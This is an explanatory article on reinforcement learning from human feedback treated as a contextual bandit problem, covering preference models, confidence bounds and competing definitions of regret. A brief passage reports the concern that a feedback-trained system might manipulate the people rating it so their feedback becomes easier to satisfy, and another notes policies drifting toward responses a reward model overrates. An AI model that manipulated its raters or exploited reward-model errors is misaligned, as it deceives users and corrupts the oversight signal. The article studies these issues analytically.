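# Learning from human feedback as a contextual bandit problem: value models of preference and their regret guarantees

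## What kind of decision problem is learning from human feedback?

Learning from human feedback means training a computer system on people's judgements of its output instead of on an objective written in advance. Its best-known use is in chatbots. Developers start with a language model, a program that has learned to continue text. They show people several of its answers to the same question, record which answers people prefer, and train the model to produce more like those. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, traces it to problems whose goals are hard to specify. Few people could write a formula for clarity, for example, even though most can tell a clear explanation from a muddled one.

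Much of the theory treats learning from human feedback as a *contextual bandit* problem. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs and learns about an action only by taking it. The name comes from slot machines, which are called "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to spend coins to find out which one pays best. In the contextual version, the gambler sees a clue before each pull, and the best machine depends on the clue.

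### One round

Suppose an assistant answers a stream of prompts, and someone asks why the sky is blue. This prompt is the context, x, which the assistant sees before it acts. The assistant then shows either one response, a, which counts as a single action regardless of its length, or two responses side by side. The person rates the one response or picks the better of the two. The learner uses this feedback to update its estimate of how much people value different responses. Then the next prompt arrives from another person, on a different topic.

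This is harder than ordinary supervised learning because each round provides so little information. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) describes a translation system that produces one output and gets a score for it, but sees no correct answer and no score for any other output. Similarly, if the assistant gave two sentences about scattered light, the rating is no direct evidence about the full page it could have written. A choice between two responses is even less informative in one respect, since both may be bad. But according to Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, a choice has the advantage of not depending on a numerical scale, which people use differently.

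A *policy*, π, such as a language model, gives each response a probability for each prompt. The *latent reward*, R*(x, a), is an unobserved number assumed to measure how much people value response a to prompt x. Ratings and choices are noisy evidence about it. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, for instance, the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' latent rewards. The learner's estimate of R* is its *value model*, which engineers usually call a reward model.

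With a latent reward in hand one can say what a learner loses by not knowing it. Let π* be the policy that gives the most valued response to every prompt. Plain *regret* after T rounds, with one response per round, is

Regret(T) = Σ [ R*(xₜ, π*(xₜ)) − R*(xₜ, aₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Each term in the sum is the value that one person missed. Nobody can compute the sum for a running assistant, because nobody observes R*, so it is used in proofs and simulations. When the assistant shows two responses at a time, the definition must also specify how to count the regret of the pair.

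### Exploration against exploitation

Suppose the assistant has only two ways to answer the question about the sky, a short answer and a longer one with an example. The latent reward is the chance of a thumbs-up, which is 0.6 for the short answer and 0.8 for the long one. The learner tries each once, then always shows whichever has the better average so far.

With probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, the short answer gets a thumbs-up on its trial and the long one does not. The short answer's average can then never fall to zero, so the learner never shows the long answer again, and the long answer's average stays at zero. The learner loses 0.2 in every later round, which adds up to about 200 over a thousand rounds and about 2,000 over ten thousand. More feedback doesn't help, because all of it is about the short answer. Because this happens with probability 0.12, the learner's expected loss is at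 least 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024 in every later round.

*Exploitation* is showing the answer that looks best now, and *exploration* is showing another because its value is uncertain. A crude remedy for the unlucky start is to explore first, showing each answer m times, and then commit to the winner. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their true values, limits the chance that the short answer looks at least as good after m trials each to e^(−0.04m). Over a thousand rounds, m = 173 brings that chance below one in a thousand, and the loss from exploring is 173 × 0.2, or about 35. Over a million rounds, a thousand times as many, m = 346 brings the chance below one in a million, and the total loss only doubles, to about 69.

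Regret of this kind is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so Regret(T)/T goes to zero. That ratio is the average loss per round, here 0.035 for the thousand rounds and 0.00007 for the million. Many guarantees in this field have the form C√T for some constant C. Dividing by T gives C/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on the average loss to a tenth. No more than Regret(T)/ε of the rounds can lose ε or more, so the share of noticeably bad answers also shrinks towards zero. The total regret may still grow without limit, and the guarantee does not ensure that any particular user gets a good answer.

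Unlike a real assistant, the toy learner could rely on the gap being at least 0.2 and could try every option. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces ("tokens"), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. *REBEL* (2024), which treats a whole response as one arm of a bandit, points out that the number of arms grows with response length. A learner on that scale needs a value model to infer the value of unrated responses from rated ones.

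### From taste tests to chatbots

Comparison data are much older than bandits that learn from them. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982), a review by one of the two statisticians behind the Bradley–Terry model, explains that paired comparison suits experiments with no natural measuring scale, especially those on taste, smell and sound. Louis Thurstone proposed a closely related model in 1927. Ernst Zermelo proposed the Bradley–Terry model itself in 1929, for chess, and Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it in 1952 through food tasting. In one of their examples, two judges each made fifteen comparisons of roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times; the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. Pooling the counts gives 8, 12 and 10, which almost completely hides the judges' strong disagreement over the first diet. Fitting a single latent reward to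 many people's preferences can hide disagreement in the same way.

When a search engine compares ranking methods on its users, it is serving them as well as collecting data, whereas a taste test only collects data. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues (conference paper 2009, journal version 2012), accounts for this by measuring regret. The search engine has several ranking methods, mixes the results of two of them into one list, and treats the user's clicks as a vote for one or the other. It incurs regret every time it includes an inferior method. The paper's algorithms explore and then commit, much like the toy learner above, but they drop weak candidates early and so use few comparisons on them.

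These "dueling bandit" algorithms looked for one method that was best for everybody. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) lets the best choice depend on the user and the query. The learner sees a context, picks two actions, observes which one wins, and is measured against the best policy in a large set. The assistant's round has the same structure when it gives two responses.

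Bandit learning reached text generation through machine translation. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, imagined a user who scores a single proposed translation. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the idea to a neural network that repeatedly observes a sentence, samples a translation, obtains feedback and updates. The network explores by sampling, and it shifts from exploration to exploitation as it concentrates its probability on one translation. Their French–English system improved by up to 5.89 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, though the users were simulated and the system needed ordinary training first. Meanwhile, researchers were developing reinforcement learning from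 human preferences on Atari games, and several laboratories applied it to language models between 2019 and 2022.

### The training pipeline as a bandit

The method used to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, became standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes its three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts, to produce a supervised model. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the pairwise comparisons in these rankings (36 comparisons for nine responses). Finally, the team trained the supervised model further on another 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its responses and a reinforcement learning algorithm to raise the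 probability of those that scored well.

Ouyang and colleagues themselves call the setting of the last step "a bandit environment". It presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, returns a reward and ends the episode. But the reward comes from the reward model, and this step uses no human labels at all. The pipeline therefore contains two bandit problems, one inside the other:

| Part of the bandit | Collecting comparisons | Reinforcement learning |
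|---|---|---|
| Context | a prompt | a prompt |
| Action | four to nine responses | one response |
| Feedback | a contractor's ranking | the reward model's score |
| What the update changes | the reward model | the language model |

Trial and error in the right-hand column takes only computing time, but it can never reveal that the reward model is wrong. Only the left-hand column provides new information about the latent reward, so guarantees about learning what people value concern that outer problem. Ouyang and colleagues note that the two steps can alternate indefinitely, with fresh comparisons on the current best policy each time, which would be the full bandit loop. In practice, most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from models already trained by reinforcement learning, so InstructGPT was close to a bandit learner that explores once and then commits. Contractors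 still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Leading models have since moved towards the full loop. Lambert reports that by 2026 their training involves many rounds, with human preferences as one source of reward alongside automatic checks of mathematics and code.

A reward model is only an estimate, and a policy trained hard to maximise it drifts towards responses that it overrates. In the last step, Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the supervised model, which serves as the *reference policy*, π₀. The penalty is 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the policy in training, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under that policy than under π₀. A response with probability 0.01 under π₀ and 0.5 under the new policy contributes log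 50, about 3.9, each time it is drawn, while one that is equally likely under both contributes nothing. A larger η weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further from π₀ to increase reward.

Plain regret does not include this penalty. Even with a perfect value model, a penalised policy still assigns some probability to the worse responses that π₀ sometimes produces, so its plain regret grows in proportion to T if η stays fixed.

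Whether regret is the right measure depends on who reads the bad answers. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats training and deployment separately. For training, it measures only the gap in average latent reward between the final policy and the best one, since a poor response shown to a paid contractor harms no customer. For deployment, it measures regret, because the assistant is serving users while it learns from them and every poor response counts.

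### What the bandit leaves out

Treating a whole response as one action loses little, even though a language model writes token by token. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that each token changes the text in a fully predictable way and the reward arrives only at the end, so there are no unknown dynamics to explore. The drawback is coarse feedback, with one reward for the whole response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with robot control, where the usual methods spread the reward over individual steps.

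A more serious omission is that the standard set-up assumes the response has no effect on the next prompt. Suppose a user asks for help with a broken program, and the assistant can either guess at the fault or ask which error message appeared. People may rate the question below the guess, although it leads to a much better second answer. The bandit learner receives only the lower rating. Including the earlier conversation in the prompt gives the assistant the information it needs, but its own replies then affect which prompts arrive. This conflicts with the analysis of Dudík and colleagues, which mostly assumes that contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The alternative is a model with a longer horizon, which credits a response for the later outcomes it makes possible.

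Users' preferences can also change over time. Yue and colleagues assume that the chance of one option beating another is "stationary over time", and a latent reward R*(x, a) that doesn't depend on time makes the same assumption. If tastes drift on their own, old comparisons become misleading, but bandit theory can at least describe this by letting the rewards vary from round to round. The problem is worse if the assistant causes the drift. Kaufmann and colleagues report a worry that a system trained on feedback may have an incentive to manipulate the people who give it, so that their feedback becomes easier to satisfy. A fixed R* assumes that responses can't alter what people value, so an assistant that slowly taught its users to expect less would incur no regret for doing so.

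## How does a value model turn comparisons into numbers?

A comparison shows which of two responses someone preferred, but not by how much. To turn comparisons into numbers, a value model needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on the latent reward. The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(a preferred to a′ | x) = σ(R*(x, a) − R*(x, a′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference in reward between two responses into the probability that a person chooses the one with the higher reward. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. The probability rises to 73% for a difference of 1, 88% for 2, and 99.3% for 5. The reward difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each extra unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

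Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in another 73 of 100. The odds are 73/27 each time, and their natural logarithm is 0.99, so the model scores A about 1 point above B and B about 1 point above C. A is then about 2 points above C, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C about 88% of the time, although nobody has compared those two answers.

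To score responses that nobody has compared, most of the theory assumes a linear value model:

R(x, a) = φ(x, a)·θ = φ₁θ₁ + … + φ_dθ_d.

Here φ(x, a) is a list of d known features of the response, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. If the features were the number of factual errors and whether the answer has an example, with weights −2 and 1, an answer with one error and an example would score −1. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) takes the features from a language model with its last layer removed, so θ is a new last layer. The features are held fixed, whereas the InstructGPT team could adjust the whole network. *Realisability* is the assumption that some θ reproduces the true reward.

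### Maximum likelihood

For comparison i, let zᵢ = φ(xᵢ, aᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, aᵢ′) be the difference between the two responses' features, and let yᵢ be 1 if the person chose aᵢ and 0 otherwise. Under the model, the observed choice had probability σ(zᵢ·θ) if yᵢ = 1 and 1 − σ(zᵢ·θ) if yᵢ = 0. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Its logarithm is the *log-likelihood*:

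ℓ(θ) = Σ [ yᵢ log σ(zᵢ·θ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(zᵢ·θ)) ].

*Maximum likelihood estimation* picks the weights θ̂ that make ℓ as large as possible, which are the weights under which the observed choices were most probable. The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), and that of log(1 − σ(u)) is −σ(u), so at the maximum

Σ (yᵢ − σ(zᵢ·θ̂)) zᵢ = 0.

Each bracket is the model's error in predicting a choice, and at the best fit these errors sum to zero when weighted by the differences in each feature. For A and B the equation reduces to 73 − 100σ(g) = 0, which gives the gap g = log(73/27) found above. The log-likelihood has no false peaks, so a computer can find the maximum by repeatedly stepping uphill. Saha and Gopalan (2020) point out in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* that this is the same estimation problem as in an older family of bandits with numerical feedback,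 with feature differences in place of features, so they could reuse existing error bounds.

Suppose another 100 people compare A with C directly and only 80 choose A. No set of rewards matches all three results, because the two gaps of 1 add up to a gap of 2, which predicts 88 wins for A. The maximum likelihood fit has two gaps of about 0.82, which predict 69, 69 and 84 wins instead of the observed 73, 73 and 80. The fitted rewards don't show that people's choices may not follow the model, which matters later for the guarantees.

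If A beats B in all 100 comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their values grows, so there is no finite best estimate. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by limiting the length of θ in advance.

Refitting also takes more computation as comparisons accumulate, because every refit goes back over all of them. Li and colleagues instead make a single update per comparison, using the newest choice and a running summary of the earlier ones, so the computation per round doesn't grow over time.

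### What comparisons cannot reveal

Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the difference R(x, a) − R(x, a′) between any two rewards. The model's predictions therefore stay the same, and c can't be determined from any number of comparisons. Answers A, B and C could be worth 2, 1 and 0, or 102, 101 and 100. When each response to a single prompt has its own weight, Zhu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to zero, which gives 1, 0 and −1.

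The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparing poems with poems and bug fixes with bug fixes can't show whether a good poem is worth more than a good bug fix. Plain regret is unaffected, since it depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. But the comparisons give no basis for treating a reward of 3 as "good enough" on every prompt.

The unit of reward is also a convention. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time, so the unit depends on how inconsistently people choose. If everyone always chose the better response, a slight improvement and a huge one would both win every comparison with the original, and nobody could tell from those results how large either improvement was.

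Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only comparisons can reliably find the language model people prefer overall, because comparisons don't measure how much each improvement matters. Choosing between two models may mean trading a corrected fact on one prompt against better style on another. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by assuming that the more strongly people prefer a response, the more often they choose it. That assumption may fail when, for instance, a trivial difference is easier to spot than an important one. Whitfill and Slocum instead collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a response. Adding these judgements to the training data gave better results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than training on comparisons alone.

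### Other models of choice

The logistic function is one of several *link functions* that turn reward differences into probabilities. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) treats them together, in a model where a person perceives each option's value with random noise and picks the option that seems better at that moment. The distribution of the noise determines the link function. Gumbel noise, which is skewed towards high values, gives the Bradley–Terry model, while Gaussian noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

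The choice of link matters little for close contests and much more for lopsided ones. In this table, A beats B and B beats C equally often, and each link predicts how often A beats C:

| Noise in perceived value | A beats C, if each known result is 73% | A beats C, if each known result is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 85% | 99.5% |
| Gumbel (Bradley–Terry) | 88% | 99.7% |
| Gaussian (Thurstone–Mosteller) | 89% | 99.95% |

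If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, C beats A once in 200 comparisons under exponential noise and once in 2,000 under Gaussian noise. Telling these rates apart takes thousands of comparisons, so in practice developers assume a link function, which converts differences in value into preference probabilities, and rarely test it at the extremes.

People can also choose among more than two responses. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to this case by making the probability of picking a response proportional to e raised to its reward. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, then under the model people pick them first 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. To get the probability of a full ranking, we remove the first choice and repeat the calculation for the rest. The probability of picking B over C is 0.73, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about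 0.49.

The InstructGPT team split each ranking into pairs and fitted Bradley–Terry to them. Those pairs aren't independent, since a ranking with A above B and B above C must also have A above C. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges to the true weights, but that with enough data the full Plackett–Luce likelihood gives a more precise estimate. Long rankings are hard for people, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice to compare no more than seven options at once. Asking only for the favourite is easier, but according to *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018), a learner that sees only the winner of each group needs about as many rounds to find a near-best option as one that sees pairs, whatever the size of the group. Asking people to rank their top few does reduce the number of rounds.

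Many annotation forms also ask whether a response is "slightly better" or "significantly better". Developers have often handled these grades by adjusting the Bradley–Terry fit. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some require a larger reward gap for a stronger preference, while others replace the label yᵢ = 1 with a fraction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises these adjustments as heuristic and proposes learning cut-off points for the reward difference. A difference that falls between two cut-offs then corresponds to "slightly better", and one above the higher cut-off to "significantly better".

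### The confidence ellipsoid and κ

A learner that explores needs a measure of the uncertainty in its estimates. After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap g is about 1/√(nσ′(g)), where σ′ is the slope of σ. At a gap of 1 the slope is 0.197, so 100 comparisons of A and B give a standard error of 0.23. The estimated gap between A and C is the sum of two such independent estimates, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 0.32. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.6, which corresponds to a probability of 80% to 93% that A beats C.

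With many features, the uncertainty depends on which features the two responses differ in. The learner keeps track of this in a matrix built from past feature differences,

V = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that keeps V invertible. The *confidence ellipsoid* is the set of all weights θ for which

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂)) ≤ β.

The learner sets the width β so that the ellipsoid contains the true weights with high probability. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions that more comparisons have tested. For a new pair with feature difference z, every θ in the ellipsoid gives a reward difference within β√(zᵀV⁻¹z) of the estimate. If z has length 1 and all past comparisons had this same difference, the square root falls from about 0.5 after four comparisons to about 0.1 after 100.

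Only differences between the responses' features enter V. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them gives no information about the first weight. With enough comparisons, the estimate of the difference between their rewards becomes as precise as one likes, but the reward of each response stays unknown.

The width β depends on how informative the comparisons are. Since the fitted weights satisfy the maximum likelihood equation, subtracting the true probabilities from both sides gives

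Σ (σ(zᵢ·θ̂) − σ(zᵢ·θ*)) zᵢ = Σ (yᵢ − σ(zᵢ·θ*)) zᵢ,

where θ* is the true weights. The right-hand side is pure noise, because each bracket is the gap between a choice and its true probability. Measured with V⁻¹, its typical size is at most √d/2. On the left, an error in a reward difference changes the predicted probability by at least the smallest slope of σ times that error. Dividing by this slope gives a bound on the error in the weights. If κ is one divided by the smallest slope over all possible reward differences, then β is roughly κ√d/2, plus logarithmic terms. Saha and Gopalan use an ellipsoid of this form that holds in every round at once, after an initial period of random comparisons.

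The slope of σ at u is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) = 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)), which is smallest at the largest possible reward difference, D. Therefore

κ = 2 + e^D + e^(−D).

κ is about 5 for D = 1, about 150 for D = 5 and about 22,000 for D = 10. When a comparison is lopsided, people's choices give little information about the size of the difference, because they almost always choose the same response. A response that is ahead by 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one that is ahead by 10.5 loses about once in 36,000. A hundred comparisons will almost certainly come out 100 to 0 in both cases. When Li and colleagues computed κ while training a language model, they got about 172, give or take 85, which corresponds to a largest difference of about 5.

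A width proportional to κ is often far too large, because it is computed as if every comparison were the least informative one possible. If D is 10 but all 100 comparisons are between two nearly equal responses, the actual standard error is 0.2, while the κ-based figure, κ/2 times 0.1, is about 1,100. Li and colleagues avoid much of this excess by weighting each comparison in the matrix by its own estimated slope, which makes the width about √d with no factor of κ. However, κ still appears in the regret bounds, and learning when reward gaps are large requires other methods.

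### Ratings against comparisons

Ratings would avoid many of these complications if people rated consistently. As Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Benefits of Diversity*, a rating is quick to give, but the best items bunch together at the top of the scale. If two excellent answers both get 10 out of 10, comparing them can still show which one the person prefers, but the person has to keep both texts in mind. Most of the studies that Fageot and colleagues review favour comparisons.

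Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, ask whether theory can explain this. Their learner has a fixed dataset and a finite number of prompts and responses. A response with true reward r gets the rating h(r, ε), where ε is Gaussian noise and the learner doesn't know h. They assume that the average rating rises with r, that the noise is symmetric and has a particular mathematical form, and that h doesn't distort rewards too sharply. Raters may therefore stretch or squeeze the scale, but their average ratings still rank responses correctly.

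Even this mild bias can slow learning. Ji and colleagues give the example of raters whose average rating is r². If the noise is equally large for every response, the average of n ratings is off by about 1/√n. Near r = 0, that error in r² becomes an error of about n^(−1/4) in r. With 10,000 ratings, for example, an error of 0.01 in r² becomes an error of 0.1 in r. Halving the loss therefore takes 16 times as many ratings, compared with four times as many when ratings are unbiased.

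Noise can do more damage when extreme ratings are common and some responses have few ratings. A cautious learner subtracts a penalty from the scores of rarely rated responses. Ji and colleagues show that if the learner bases this penalty only on the variance of the noise, its loss may not shrink at all as the dataset grows. In their construction, n ratings cover a problem with n² responses, and each inferior response has at most one rating. By luck, one of these inferior responses is likely to get a rating so high that it still looks best after the penalty. Since the number of responses grows with the data, the result is a warning about sparse data and doesn't show that ratings fail on a fixed problem. A learner that knows the full distribution of the noise can choose a penalty that works.

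For comparisons, Ji and colleagues adapt a result of Zhu and colleagues in which the loss shrinks like 1/√n, provided the data cover the responses the best policy would give. But the theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, which means it assumes there is no bias. The theorem's constant can also be very large. With 100 prompt–response pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant includes κ for D = 10, although these rewards can differ by at most 1.

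Ji and colleagues then give both kinds of feedback the same bias, so that people choose according to the distorted reward. For one prompt with two responses, comparisons lose their advantage, and ratings need fewer samples unless they are very noisy. If the gap between the two responses' rewards is small, n comparisons estimate it with a standard error of about 2/√n. With n ratings, half for each response, the standard error is 2s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of one rating. Ratings are therefore more precise whenever s is below 1, the full width of the reward scale.

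However, this result depends heavily on the reward scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that people choose the best response over the worst only 73% of the time. If they chose the best one 99.3% of the time, ratings would be better only for s below 0.2. Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons probably succeed in practice because people's choices are less biased and less noisy than their ratings. That is a reasonable explanation of the experimental results, but their theorems don't measure how biased people are.

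A system can also learn from both ratings and comparisons. Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose reward the model learns. A thumbs-up then means that the response beat this benchmark. If people judge responses to different prompts against the same benchmark, ratings can also put those responses on a common scale, which comparisons within prompts cannot do. In simulations with a fixed budget, combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the learner used its comparisons on those items.

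## What does regret count when the feedback is a comparison?

Plain regret is defined for an assistant that shows one response per round. When the assistant shows two, researchers must also decide whether a bad response counts if a good one was shown with it, and whether to measure the loss as an amount of reward or a share of people's choices. They have made these choices differently, so "regret" may refer to different losses in different papers.

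Suppose an assistant can give three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, with latent rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose A over B 62% of the time and A over C 73% of the time.

### Both responses, or only the better one

The usual choice is *average regret*, which averages the losses from the two responses:

Average regret(T) = Σ [ R*(xₜ, aₜ*) − ½(R*(xₜ, aₜ) + R*(xₜ, aₜ′)) ],

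where aₜ* is the best response to prompt xₜ. Showing A with C costs ½(0 + 1) = 0.5. Because of the factor ½, T comparisons have half the regret of showing the same 2T responses one at a time. Saha and Gopalan use this correspondence to carry a lower bound over from ordinary bandits to comparisons.

Average regret suits cases where a person has to look at both responses. When a search engine mixes two rankings into one list, for instance, every result from the worse ranking takes up a place that a better result could have had.

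*Weak regret* counts only the better response:

Weak regret(T) = Σ [ R*(xₜ, aₜ*) − max{R*(xₜ, aₜ), R*(xₜ, aₜ′)} ].

Showing A with C now adds no regret. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) gives the example of a food delivery app, whose user loses nothing as long as her favourite restaurant is among the suggestions. This reasoning fits a pair of chatbot answers less well, because the user may pick the worse one and rely on it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who sees A and C picks C 27% of the time, and relying on C means a loss of 1. If people rely on the answer they pick, their expected loss is 0.27, even though the weak regret is zero.

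The two versions also differ in how much regret the learner incurs by exploring. Average regret reaches zero only when the learner pairs A with itself. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that such a learner has effectively stopped gathering information. Under weak regret, the learner can keep testing A against the other answers without adding regret. Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, does this by keeping a champion and comparing it with one challenger after another. The more often the champion has won, the larger the deficit a challenger has to make up. With a fixed set of options, the expected weak regret stays below a constant however long the algorithm runs. Under average regret, which counts both responses, every algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least like log T.

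Weak regret never exceeds average regret, so any upper bound on average regret also holds for weak regret. The advantage of weak regret can disappear when prompts change. Bengs and colleagues prove that weak regret then grows at least like √(dT) in the worst case, the same order as Saha and Gopalan's lower bound for average regret. This doesn't contradict Chen and Frazier, because their constant gets larger as the best options get closer together, and Bengs and colleagues set no minimum gap.

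Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) write in *Neural Dueling Bandits* that a learner with sublinear regret will eventually show only the best option. That claim is too strong for both weak and average regret. A learner that shows A with C forever has zero weak regret. A learner that shows A twice in most rounds but tries C in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a total average regret of at most √T over T rounds, yet it never stops showing C.

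### Lost choices instead of lost reward

*Preference regret* replaces the loss in reward with a loss in the probability of being chosen:

Preference regret(T) = Σ ½[ P(aₜ* preferred to aₜ) + P(aₜ* preferred to aₜ′) − 1 ].

For the pair A and C, this is ½(0.5 + 0.731 − 1), or about 0.116. Yue and colleagues, who introduced regret in these units, interpret it as a share of users. If each user compared A with one of the two answers shown, picked at random, 61.6% would prefer A, which is 11.6 percentage points more than the 50% who would if both answers were A.

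| Answers shown | Average regret | Weak regret | Preference regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.061 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.116 |
| B and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.122 |
| B and C | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.177 |

Researchers also use the name *strong regret* for at least three quantities. Yue and colleagues define it as the sum of the two lost probabilities, Busa-Fekete and colleagues define it as the larger of the two, and Chen and Frazier define it as 1 in every round unless both responses are the best one. Showing B with C therefore has a strong regret of 0.354, 0.231 or 1, depending on the definition.

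When reward gaps are small, average and preference regret are nearly interchangeable. Saha and Gopalan show that if no response is more than 1 below the best,

Average regret / (4e) ≤ Preference regret ≤ Average regret / 2.

To see why, let u be the gap in reward between the best response and another one. The lost probability is σ(u) − ½ = (e^u − 1) / (2(e^u + 1)). The numerator is at least u, and for u up to 1 the denominator is at most 2(e + 1), which is less than 4e, so the lost probability is at least u/(4e). The upper bound holds because the slope of σ is at most ¼. For gaps in this range, preference regret is between 23% and 25% of average regret, which is a tighter range than the theorem requires. A √T bound on one therefore gives a √T bound on the other.

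This stops holding for large rewards because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose A, B and C were worth 10, 5 and 0. Showing C twice would give an average regret of 10 and a preference regret of 0.49995, while showing B twice would give 5 and 0.493. Showing B instead of C would therefore halve the loss in reward but hardly change the preference regret.

The gap between lost reward and lost winning probability grows much larger if the learner measures preference against a weak opponent instead of the best response. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of regret that compares how often the best response beats some fixed policy with how often the learner's response does. If that policy always gives C, then A wins 99.995% of the time and B wins 99.33%. Giving B instead of A loses 5 in reward but only 0.0066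 in winning probability, a ratio of about 750 to 1, and this ratio grows exponentially with the rewards. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, two ways of choosing comparisons produced language models that beat the starting model almost equally often, 86.95% and 86.83% of the time, but the reward model gave their responses average scores of −3.35 and −4.09.

### Regret relative to a reference policy

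*KL-regularised regret* changes what counts as the best policy. It gives each policy the value

J(π) = E[R*(x, a)] − (1/η) E[KL(π ‖ π₀)],

where a comes from π, and adds up J(π*_η) − J(πₜ) over the rounds, with π*_η the policy that maximises J. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use the fact that π*_η gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a | x)e^(ηR*(x, a)). If the reference policy picks A, B and C equally often and η = 2, the three weights are e², e and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The average reward of this policy is 0.79. It loses about 0.21 in every round compared with always giving A, yet its KL-regularised regret is zero.

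| Policy | Reward lost per round | KL-regularised regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.155 |
| KL-optimal policy | 0.212 | 0 |
| Always A | 0 | 0.204 |

By this measure, always giving A, the best answer, is worse than not training at all, because the penalty of ½ log 3, or 0.55, exceeds the 0.5 gain in reward over the reference policy.

KL-regularised regret measures loss in the developer's objective, since a person who reads an answer doesn't experience the KL penalty. Developers use the penalty to guard against errors in the value model. But J contains the true reward, so this definition of regret makes staying close to the reference policy a goal in itself.

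Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that many applications need only the response that the value model ranks first. He defines *temperature-zero regret* as

Σ E[ R*(x, a*(x)) − R*(x, âₜ(x)) ],

where a*(x) is the best response and âₜ(x) is the one with the highest estimated reward after the earlier rounds. The name comes from language models, where a temperature of zero means always picking the likeliest option.

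This version and KL-regularised regret can rank two value models differently. Suppose one value model gives A, B and C the scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0. The first scores A highest, so its temperature-zero regret is 0, while the second scores B highest and has a regret of 0.5. But the first badly underestimates the differences between A, B and C, so with η = 2 its policy chooses C 27% of the time. Its KL-regularised regret is 0.095 per round, compared with 0.079 for the second.

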